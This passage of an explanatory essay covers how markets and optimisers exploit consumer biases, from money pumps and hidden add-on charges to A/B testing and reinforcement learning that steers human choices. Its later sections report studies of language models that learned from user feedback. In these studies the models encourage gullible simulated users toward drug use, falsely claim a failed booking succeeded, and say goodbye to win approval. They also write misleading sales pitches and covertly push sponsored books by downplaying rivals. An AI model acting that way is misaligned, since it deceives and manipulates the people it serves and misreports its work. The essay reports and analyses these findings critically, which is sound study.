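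Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed the existing data and reached a milder conclusion. They find that incentives have little effect on the overall rate of reversals but bring people's choices and prices closer together on average. The results with good incentives fit a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them. This would matter to a trader, who can profit once from a random error but needs a lasting inconsistency to keep profiting.

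### What people do when someone pumps them

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the experimenter explained the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student prefers to play the safe bet but has priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talks him through buying the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safe bet and selling that for 401, one point more than his own price. The student notices during the swap that he is losing points, and he laughs at his own reasoning. To avoid losing points this way, he would have to price the long shot below 400 or choose it over the safe bet. He says he would be lowering the price "just to make myself look rational", and he still wants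 to play the safe bet.

He lost no actual points, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review experiments in which people did lose money. In a 1990 study by Chu and Chu, participants whose answers conflicted had to make the losing trades. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson even carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their price for the long shot. In a later study, teaching people about the pump with made-up examples had the same effects. This is consistent with the interviews, where the imaginary pump persuaded three of the five students who had held out.

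Loomes and colleagues doubt that these lessons reveal much about ordinary shopping. In the experiments, people lost money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone tries to exploit a customer's inconsistent preferences so openly, except in a confidence trick. People probably avoid those tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers' offers on the doorstep, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

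People learn less from ordinary markets. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids were generally consistent with their choices. Loomes and colleagues suggest that copying may explain some of this. In these auctions, the person who asked the least sold her bet at the second-lowest asking price. That price was below what most people had asked, so anyone who took it as a hint would ask for less next time. The effect would be greatest for the long shot, because people are less sure what it is worth. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had recognised a mistake. When Loomes and colleagues ran their own repeated markets and controlled for copying, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline.

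People also make many mistakes in markets without losing money. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a buyer willing to pay more for a mug than it is worth to her loses money only if the price falls between that value and the most she would pay. At any other price, nothing prompts her to lower her limit next time.

### Consistent buyers can still overpay

The pump is also needlessly complicated, because the trader could profit from the woman with the two bets just by selling her the long shot once. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that reversals arise mainly because people overprice long shots, not because their underlying preferences run in a circle. If so, the woman loses money as soon as she buys the long shot for $6, since her own choice implies that it is worth less to her than a bet she values at $4.

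People can overpay without being inconsistent. Suppose another woman would normally pay up to $10 for a bottle of wine, but after a wine club asks whether she would buy one for $40, she is willing to pay $15. Because of coherent arbitrariness, her other valuations shift to be consistent with this one, so no trader can profit by leading her through a circle of trades. Yet if the club sells her a bottle for $15 every week, she pays $5 more each time than she would have without the first question. That comes to $260 a year, whereas the trader with the pump earns $2 a round and has to stop when his victim notices.

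To detect the loss, an observer would need to know what she would have paid if the club had never mentioned $40, and her later purchases don't reveal this.

Advice to be more consistent might not help either. The woman with the two bets could protect herself from the pump by putting her prices in the same order as her choice. She could do this by lowering her price for the long shot to $3, but she could also do it by raising her price for the safe bet to $7, which would leave her willing to pay even more than before.

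Lichtenstein and Slovic were reluctant to call their participants irrational, because a crude method of pricing bets saves effort and may cost little as long as the world "is not designed to take advantage" of it. That condition is much less likely to hold for a customer than for someone guessing the length of a river, because sellers profit from finding out where her methods fail.

How much the wine buyer loses also depends on who else is selling. If a shop next door has the same bottle for $9, she can buy it there, even though her inflated limit is still $15. But competition protects her in this way only if she can compare what the two sellers will really charge her.

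### Why a rival gains nothing by exposing a hidden charge

In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson published a model of markets in which some buyers can't make that comparison because they don't think about part of the price. That part is the charge for a *shrouded add-on*, an extra that the seller keeps out of view until the buyer has committed, such as printer ink or hotel parking. Gabaix and Laibson showed why a rival may gain nothing by exposing the charge.

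Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Parking costs the hotel nothing, but it charges guests $40, the most it can get away with. Half of its guests compare only room prices when they book and pay for parking when they arrive. The other half know about the charge and park a few streets away, an inconvenience they would pay up to $10 to avoid.

The hotel therefore earns an average of $20 per guest from parking. Other hotels do the same, and they compete by cutting their room prices until no profit is left:

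room price = $100 − (0.5 × $40) = $80

Now a rival offers a room with parking included for $100 and advertises what the other hotels charge for parking. Guests who ignore the advertisement book an $80 room at one of the other hotels because it looks cheaper. Guests who read it learn that they can book the $80 room and park a few streets away, for a total of $90 including the inconvenience, so they also stay with the other hotels. To attract the guests who read the advertisement, the rival would have to charge less than $90 for a room and parking that cost $100 to provide. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

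The other hotels have no reason to be more open either, since any guest they inform stops paying them $40.

Guests who overlook the charge pay $120 for a night that costs the hotel $100, and their extra $20 covers the loss on a guest who pays $80. Uninformed guests therefore subsidise informed ones, who have little reason to want the practice to end. In the dark-pattern experiments, the design was more likely to push less educated people into accepting a plan. If the same is true of hidden charges, less educated customers subsidise more educated ones. The $10 of trouble that informed guests take to avoid the charge is wasted, because the hotel's parking spaces cost nothing to use.

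The rival fails only if enough guests overlook the charge. Shrouding survives when the discount it pays for is larger than the trouble of avoiding the charge:

share who overlook the charge × charge > trouble of avoiding it

In this example, the share has to be more than 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter. The table compares two cases:

| Guests who overlook the charge | Room price | Total for those guests | Total for informed guests, including trouble | Rival's price with parking |
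|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 | $120 | $90 | $100 |
| 20% | $92 | $132 | $102 | $100 |

When only 20% of guests overlook the charge, the discount is too small to keep informed guests, who save $2 by going to the rival. Anyone who learns about the charge from the rival's advertisement will also switch, so disclosing it is profitable. Making the charge easier to avoid helps shrouding survive. If an app reduced the trouble of finding parking to the equivalent of $2, shrouding would survive even if only 6% of guests overlooked the charge.

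The model also assumes that some buyers don't suspect a high price when none is listed. If every guest expected parking to be expensive at any hotel that didn't list the price on its website, hotels would gain nothing by leaving it out.

In this model, hotels take advantage of their guests but end up no richer, because competition forces them to spend the gains on cheaper rooms. They would keep some of the gains if something stopped them from cutting the visible price far enough. Suppose a bank account costs $50 a year to run and brings in an average of $80 in fees that customers overlook. To pass the $30 profit on to customers, banks would have to pay people $30 a year to hold an account, which would attract people who wanted only the payment. Banks may therefore make the account free and keep the $30.

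### What competition does prevent

Laibson also co-wrote one of the main arguments that competition protects buyers. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) study an economy in which people may have unusual preferences that change over time and mistaken beliefs about what they will do later. Competition in this economy still prevents a *Dutch book*, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off than when she started. They accept that a monopolist could exploit the same people.

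The trader with the two bets is effectively a monopolist, because the woman has nobody else to trade with. Suppose instead that many traders buy and sell both bets, and competition has set the price of the long shot at $3.90 and the safe bet at $3.80. She buys the long shot for $3.90. When she swaps it for the safe bet, she also gets the 10-cent difference. She then sells the safe bet for $3.80 and has the same amount of money she began with. Her preferences may still be circular, but in every trade she gets as much market value as she gives up. Any trader who demanded $6 for the long shot would lose her business to the others.

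This protection is weaker when trading costs money. If each of the three trades carried a 10-cent commission, she would lose 30 cents every time round. But if she could foresee ending up back where she started, she would never make the first trade. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), concludes that when trades are costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. That is not much of a restriction, since people do misjudge it. The people surveyed about gyms, for example, expected to go more than twice as often as actual members did.

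### The assumptions behind the two results

The two models differ in when competition operates. In Laibson and Yariv's economy, a person can always turn to another seller, so nobody can charge her more than the market price. In the hotel example, competition ends when the guest arrives, because she has already booked the room and has only one seller for parking at the door. The result would change if guests could buy parking in advance from competing hotels and thought to compare its price.

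They also set different standards for harm. A Dutch book leaves its victim back where she started, with less money. A guest who pays $120 for a room and parking gets a night's stay, which may be worth $150 to her, so she hasn't been the victim of one. But she paid $20 more than the stay cost to provide and $40 more than the informed guest paid the same hotel. The hotel example therefore doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv, who rule out a much more extreme kind of loss. A proof that competitive markets prevent Dutch books is weak evidence that consumers get a fair price.

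Competition also doesn't stop people from buying things they don't want. Suppose a gym membership costs $40 a month to provide, and competition has brought the price down to $40. A woman who values each visit at $8 and expects to go ten times a month will gladly pay that. If she goes only once a month, she loses $32 each month. A rival gym could tell her that she'll rarely go, but then she wouldn't buy its membership either.

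## Optimising for a choice without knowing why people make it

The trader with the two bets had to know which bet his customer preferred and what she would pay for each. A shop that tests versions of its website needs to know much less. Suppose it shows each visitor one of three pages at random and keeps the second because it sells the most kettles. The extra sales may have come from a high list price, a pre-ticked box or a sharper photograph. The shop's software only counted sales and has no representation of anchors or defaults.

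An *optimiser* is any process, human or machine, that tries variants and keeps those that score best on a target. With data on what people do, it can find and use a bias without having any concept of it. But the cue that triggers the bias has to be among the variants tried, and the effect has to be large enough to show up in the data. Lyft tried fares ending in 99 cents and saw no benefit because its test was too small to detect one.

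The score also treats helpful and harmful changes alike. A page that sells more kettles by mentioning the two-year guarantee scores the same as one that achieves the same increase by hiding the delivery charge.

### Picking the best of 1,000 pages

The usual tool is an *A/B test*, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. Suppose 10% of a shop's visitors normally buy, and the shop tries 1,000 new versions of its page on 500 visitors each. The average version makes no difference. The true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the versions would sell to between 8% and 12% of visitors in the long run. (That spread is plausible, since most nudges in the American government trials changed behaviour by between −2 and +8 points.)

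The shop keeps the version with the best measured sales. Its true gain takes four steps to work out:

1. With 500 visitors, chance typically moves a version's measured sales by √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 points.
2. Real differences and chance together give the measured results a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.34²) ≈ 2.41 points.
3. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 3.24 × 2.41 ≈ 7.8 points better than the original page.
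4. Only 2² ÷ (2² + 1.34²) ≈ 69% of the variation in the results is real, so the winner's true gain is about 0.69 × 7.8 ≈ 5.4 points.

The shop expects 17.8% of visitors to buy, but only 15.4% do. Sales still rise by more than half, even though the changes tested have an average effect of zero. The low average effect of nudges is therefore a poor guide to what a seller can achieve by testing a thousand of them.

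Traffic limits the gain. The shop used 500,000 visitors in all, and it could have divided them differently:

| Versions | Visitors per version | Winner's apparent gain (points) | Winner's true gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

If the shop tests ten versions of the page, it can measure each one accurately, but probably none of them is outstanding. Among 5,000 versions, several probably are, but the shop can't tell them from versions that scored well by chance.

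How much the versions differ matters even more. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the winner of the 1,000-page test would look 4.6 points better than the original but really be about 0.6 points better. A thousand headlines by the same copywriter may well differ that little. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is most likely to be wrong at its far edge, where the winner comes from.

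None of these steps depends on why the winning page sells more.

### Rewards that people never see

An A/B test ends with one page for everyone, but a program that reacts to each person's latest choice can do more. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration using a simple game. Players chose between a left and a right square on a screen 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had won a cent and a sad face if they had won nothing. They never found out what the other square would have paid.

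Before each choice, a program placed a reward behind the left square, the right one, both or neither. It was designed to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It could not simply reward the target more often, because it had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole game.

Dezfouli and his colleagues first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, using records of 484 people who had played under ordinary conditions. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained the program against it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher score. The program scored whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people.

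When 157 new people played against the trained program, they chose the target 70% of the time.

The program could do this because a reward affects only people who find it. Suppose it places every reward when it correctly predicts that a player has an 80% chance of choosing the target. She will collect about 20 of the target's 25 rewards, but only about five of the 25 behind the other square. She could reasonably conclude that the target had more rewards.

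The researchers had to watch the program play simulated games to find out how it used this advantage. It often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the program used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target only now and then to save rewards for later. If the player switched to the other square, the program rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back. For them, the program put a reward behind the other square just after they had left it.

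Nobody had programmed these tactics, and they depended closely on how the player learned. Dezfouli and his colleagues also trained a version of the program against Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays. The table shows how often each version's opponent chose the target:

| Program trained against | Playing the simulated people | Playing Q-learning |
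|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.4% |

Each version lost most of its influence when it faced the other kind of player. So the program had to predict people's choices accurately, but it didn't have to explain them.

### Why real people were harder to steer

The program did better against the simulated people (76.4%) than against real ones (70%). Dezfouli and his colleagues suggest that the 157 new players may have differed from the 484 whose choices trained the network. They also warn that such a program can push a simulated player into situations that were rare in the original data, where the network's predictions are poor. A program trained on a model exploits the model's errors as well as people's real habits, but exploiting those errors doesn't work on real people. The winner of the A/B test does worse than its test result suggested for much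 the same reason.

Dezfouli and colleagues kept their network small because a larger one could have made the problem worse by fitting quirks in the data. They used only ten units to represent everything a player had learned so far.

The second task tested attention. Over 350 rounds, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared in only 10% of rounds. The program could choose the order of the rounds, but it couldn't change the number of each kind or see how anyone responded. After training on a model of 770 people's behaviour, it spread the rare shapes across the session, with more towards the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase on the 9.5 made when the order was random.

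The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner could return any share of the total. The partner was the program, in one of two versions trained on a model of 232 people. One version was trained to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a partner that repaid at random.

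The other version tried to equalise both sides' total earnings, and the earnings gap between it and its 155 partners was smaller than when repayments were random. It also began with generous repayments to encourage investment, since there had to be gains before the two sides could share them. Both versions steered people with the same method, but only the first exploited them, because it was scored on its own earnings.

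### Predicting who is easy to steer

A seller could save effort by knowing in advance whom a program like this can influence. In *Attractor Inversion*, a reanalysis presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues argue that this can be predicted. They fitted even smaller networks, with four units, to choices from the two-square game and the attention task. They then looked for the level at which a person's preference would settle if the same event kept repeating, such as choosing an option and winning nothing.

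In ordinary play of the two-square game, that level was slightly against the option (−0.24 on a log-odds scale, or about 44%). When a program controlled the rewards, the level was clearly in favour (+1.11, or about 75%). On this account, steering works by changing what people do when the rewards stop, so that they stay with an option that no longer rewards them, rather than by persuading them one choice at a time.

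People's starting level predicted how far the program could move them, with a correlation of −0.60, and 36% of people resisted. By contrast, researchers have found no reliable way to identify people who are susceptible to anchoring. But part of the correlation may be automatic, because if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting level, someone who starts low has further to rise.

George and his colleagues also propose a way to detect steering from outside. An auditor would fit one of these small networks to each user's record and flag anyone whose level had moved outside the normal range. To know what is normal, the auditor would need records of people nobody was steering, which may be hard to find for an app that has adjusted its rewards since its launch.

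### A competition between models and intuition

The two-square game came from a contest announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The paper asked whether mathematical models of choice can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb, and invited anyone to submit a way of placing the rewards. The rules were the same, with 25 rewards for each option over 100 choices. In the static track, entrants fixed the placement of every reward in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each player's choices.

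There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, so nobody can test them all on people. A model can search them much faster, provided it is the right model. Dan and Loewenstein showed this with a simulated player that followed the Q-learning formula:

| How the designer placed the rewards | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, the others last | 55% | – |
| Tuned to the correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
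| Tuned to a different model | 53% | 52% |

A schedule tuned to the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, giving more players to the entries that were doing well. This is also a sensible way for a shop to save traffic in an A/B test. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the approach based on mathematical models was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule came from a model called CATIE, which combines several habits, such as following recent trends and repeating the last choice. It beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. Plonsky, who co-wrote the paper, had designed CATIE with Ido Erev.

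Yet RaCaS, the program with the strongest effect in either track of the competition, had no mathematical model of choice. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that it got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. They submitted two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% with 262 people in total.

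RaCaS rewarded choices of the target in a regular pattern. It rewarded every second choice at first, then every third, then every fourth, so that players could spot the pattern and follow it as it changed. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until she returned to the target. The program placed most of the other option's rewards at moments when the pattern led her to expect a reward from the target, so she was unlikely to find them, and left the rest for the end of the game.

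The idea came from watching people play. *Behind RaCaS*, the designers' account, describes colleagues who tried early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they apparently concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and his colleagues describe an earlier version of the organisers' paper as covering the static track, whereas RaCaS competed in the dynamic one. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about 5 points, which puts that schedule at around 65%. The RaCaS team had also entered the static track with a schedule based on intuition, which put the target's rewards early and hid the others. That schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner.

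CATIE won the static track but only narrowly beat the best intuitive entry. Responding to each player mattered more than whether the designers used a model or intuition. RaCaS gained 5 or 6 points over its designers' own static schedule, close to the 6 points Dan and Loewenstein found in their simulation.

A fair comparison of models and ideas in the dynamic track would need an equally strong entry based on a model. The closest is the program Dezfouli and his colleagues trained, which reached 70% under the same rules with players from the same recruitment site. The comparison is rough because the players were different, but a network built without regularity or any other psychological concept did about as well as a program two researchers designed around an insight into human nature.

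A designer can steer people's choices successfully and still be wrong about why the method works. Shani-Narkiss and his colleagues believe that people stayed with the target because regularity is attractive in itself, but the design of RaCaS casts some doubt on this. It also hid the other option's rewards, so players who tried that option had good reason to think it paid less. The team accept that their data can't separate a taste for patterns from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty.

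Measuring the trained network against a 50% baseline also exaggerates the benefit of training. A fixed schedule based on common sense got people to choose the target 64% of the time, so the network added only about 6 points to what two doctoral students could achieve without one.

### What the players lost

People steered by RaCaS won about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who faced other entries typically won 29 or 30 cents. Within the RaCaS group, players who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 cents on average and the rest won 24.6, since a player who rarely tried one option missed most of its rewards.

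These amounts are tiny, so the players' behaviour is a weak guide to larger decisions. The players also had only the rewards to help them choose between the two squares, whereas someone choosing a bank account can read the terms or ask a friend. Although the effect size of 1.16 for RaCaS is far above that of a typical nudge, a bank might not be able to steer its customers as strongly. However, a bank has more than 100 chances to influence each customer and doesn't have to divide its rewards equally.

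### Language models trained on clicks

A program that places rewards has only a few possible actions, while a language model can write almost anything, including text that uses techniques that human copywriters use. A company can train a language model in the same way, by scoring its writing on how people respond.

Meta has done this with advertisements on Facebook. Its tools suggest other versions of a text that an advertiser enters. The original language model behind them imitated good examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new one trained on the results of past advertisements. The researchers collected pairs of ads that were identical except for the text and recorded which had drawn the higher share of clicks, but not why people clicked. They trained a second model on these pairs to predict which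 of two texts would do better, then trained the language model to write texts that the second model scored highly.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, the company randomly assigned each of 34,849 American advertisers one of the two models. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from roughly 1% to 13%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

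Some of the gain may come from the number of versions rather than better writing. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing version more often. As with the 1,000 pages, having more versions to choose from raises the expected result of the winner even if the average version is no better.

The trial involved real people, but it measured clicks, which take only a moment, because purchases were too rare to train on. The new texts may have used urgency or flattering comparisons, or they may have described the product more clearly. The result is therefore good evidence that training on behaviour can change behaviour at scale, but it isn't evidence of exploitation. The researchers had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts, an early sign that it was learning unintended ways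 to score well.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Work by another Meta team gives a clearer example of a model that picked up a cue without understanding it. Users of the company's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a target because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a model on a million past replies to predict hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot to get more of them. The training also rewarded both versions for helpfulness and safety, but it gave hearts three times as much weight in one version as in the other.

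Han and his colleagues then compared these versions with an ordinary one on real users, with at least a million messages for each:

| | Ordinary version | Some weight on hearts | More weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The version trained with more weight on hearts began to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in every reply. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

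The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts, since they appear in so few replies. Han and his colleagues think a more cheerful tone explains more of it. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship advice and casual company. The goodbyes show a weakness of learning from past behaviour, since a cue can accompany approval without causing it. A test on real users can catch such an error, as this one did.

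The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Its confidence interval, 19% to 37%, is calculated as if every message were independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is greater. The benefit to the company is also doubtful, because it wanted users to come back, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations may not achieve that even if it gets more hearts.

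### Models that target the few who respond

If only a small minority responds to a harmful tactic, an A/B test will usually reject it. Suppose that flattering people's worst ideas raises approval by one point for each of two users in a hundred and lowers it by one point for each of the other 98. Using the tactic on everyone would lower total approval by 96 points. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can flatter only the two users who respond well and raise total approval by 2 points.

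In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to do this. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings of its own replies. Other language models simulated all the users.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, and these users approved when it encouraged them to give in. The others approved of sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

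In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users rated it poorly when it admitted the failure. Although nobody had instructed it to persuade or deceive anyone, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

These results show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people. The researchers decided which users would reward bad advice and put clues to this in the users' descriptions. A real chatbot would have to find its own clues. Finding them may be easy for loneliness or dependence, which people reveal as they talk, and much harder for susceptibility to anchoring.

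Williams and his colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training reduced the harm only slightly, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Having another model remove the worst conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation, because training with such a filter favours tactics that the filter doesn't detect.

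### Models trained to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, said which they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. A separate model then checked the pitches for false or misleading claims.

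They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different training methods:

| Model and training method | Gain in share of customers won (points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with customers' comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
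| Qwen, winning pitches only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with customers' comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. That difference could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the checking model three times and got similar answers, which shows that the checker is consistent but not that a new set of products would give the same result.

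Qwen had the largest relative rise in misleading pitches but sold almost nothing extra, so the figures also don't support the idea that selling more requires deception. Perhaps training on short, confident pitches makes a model more careless with facts whether or not customers respond. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer might well prefer that pitch, but the same kind of error could also appear in one that persuaded nobody.

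El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons between two descriptions (56.2%), participants said the trained Llama model's version would make them more likely to buy. The figure for simulated customers was 55.9%, so in this case training against simulated people carried over to real ones. But participants spent no money and had to pick one of the two descriptions, whereas a shopper can choose to buy nothing.

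## What conversational AI systems have achieved as persuaders

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot could steer people's choice of book. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive afterwards from 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. A fifth of the books each reader saw were "sponsored". These were chosen at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others.

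Some readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them sponsored. One version of the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade readers to choose it. The table shows the results, along with a score for how well readers identified the books the system was promoting:

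| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to how often readers chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them led at least 34 more readers in every 100 to choose one. All five models were about equally persuasive.

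Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough to protect shoppers. More than half of readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels, but the experiment was too small to show how much the labels helped. The 95% confidence interval for the labels' effect runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have removed more than a third of the chatbot's advantage over chance, or none of it. The researchers also recruited the label group two weeks after the other readers, so assignment was not fully random.

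Hiding the intent to persuade roughly halved both the chatbot's advantage over chance, from 41 points to 21, and the detection score.

### What readers noticed and whether they changed their minds

Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether the chatbot had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each reader's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books without labels, only 22% of readers noticed any bias, but those who did were right about which books it favoured 80% of the time. Most readers therefore missed the persuasion because they didn't suspect bias, rather than because they named the wrong books.

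The score for labelled books probably understates what readers knew. A reader who saw the word "Sponsored" but thought the chatbot had been fair would say she noticed no bias, and so would score zero.

The readers then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version, and chance could explain the differences. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced readers, who would otherwise have given up their books more readily. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored book was also one of the five best matches for the reader's request, so the reader had little reason to value it less than another book.

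Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let readers choose again. This is close to the test of regret suited to the shopper with the overpriced vacuum cleaner. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now took the dollar. The share also fell by 3 points among readers whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, so part of the drop may reflect annoyance at the experiment. The test could also miss regret, because readers who wished they had chosen a different book could only swap theirs for a dollar.

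### Playing down the other books

When told to persuade, the chatbots almost always used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books and almost never did so about other books. They often linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about it on average. They gave the other books more caveats and warnings, or a flat description that offered no reason to read them. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

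Playing down the alternatives predicted success, but praise had no clear association with it. In the researchers' statistical model, conversations in which the chatbot added caveats to every book except the sponsored one were 21 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that treated all the books alike. Describing the other books flatly was associated with a 19-point increase, and linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes with a 12-point increase.

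That doesn't mean praise is useless, because nearly every conversation contained it and there were hardly any without it for comparison. The chatbots also adapted their tactics to each reader, so differences between readers may explain some of the pattern. Better evidence comes from the chatbots told to hide their intent, because that instruction was assigned at random. They largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, made fewer links to readers' tastes, and persuaded fewer people. The changes in tactics account for a little over half of that drop in persuasion.

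### Choosing a different book without paying more

The readers paid nothing, and most evidently cared little which book they got. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of readers preferred $1 to a book, and in a pilot study almost everyone preferred $2. People with such weak preferences are easy to redirect, just as people who are unsure what a keyboard is worth to them are easier to influence with an anchor. Someone who has wanted a particular novel for months would probably be much harder to persuade.

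The experiment therefore measures which book people chose, and gives no sign that the chatbot made them willing to pay more. If it had, more readers should have turned down the dollar. Readers who used the chatbot instructed to persuade turned down the dollar 4.6 percentage points more often than those who used the search page, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A sponsor would still gain from this kind of influence, because its books would take sales from other publishers. The reader may lose little or nothing when she gets one well-matched book instead of another.

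Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) found in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that a chatbot could change which products people preferred without their noticing. There is less evidence on spending. Zac and Gal studied real purchases in a laboratory in *The price of advice*. According to ProMarket, they found that chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, with no clear improvement in quality. If so, people may overpay even when no sponsor is involved.

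### When the chatbot recommends the worse fund

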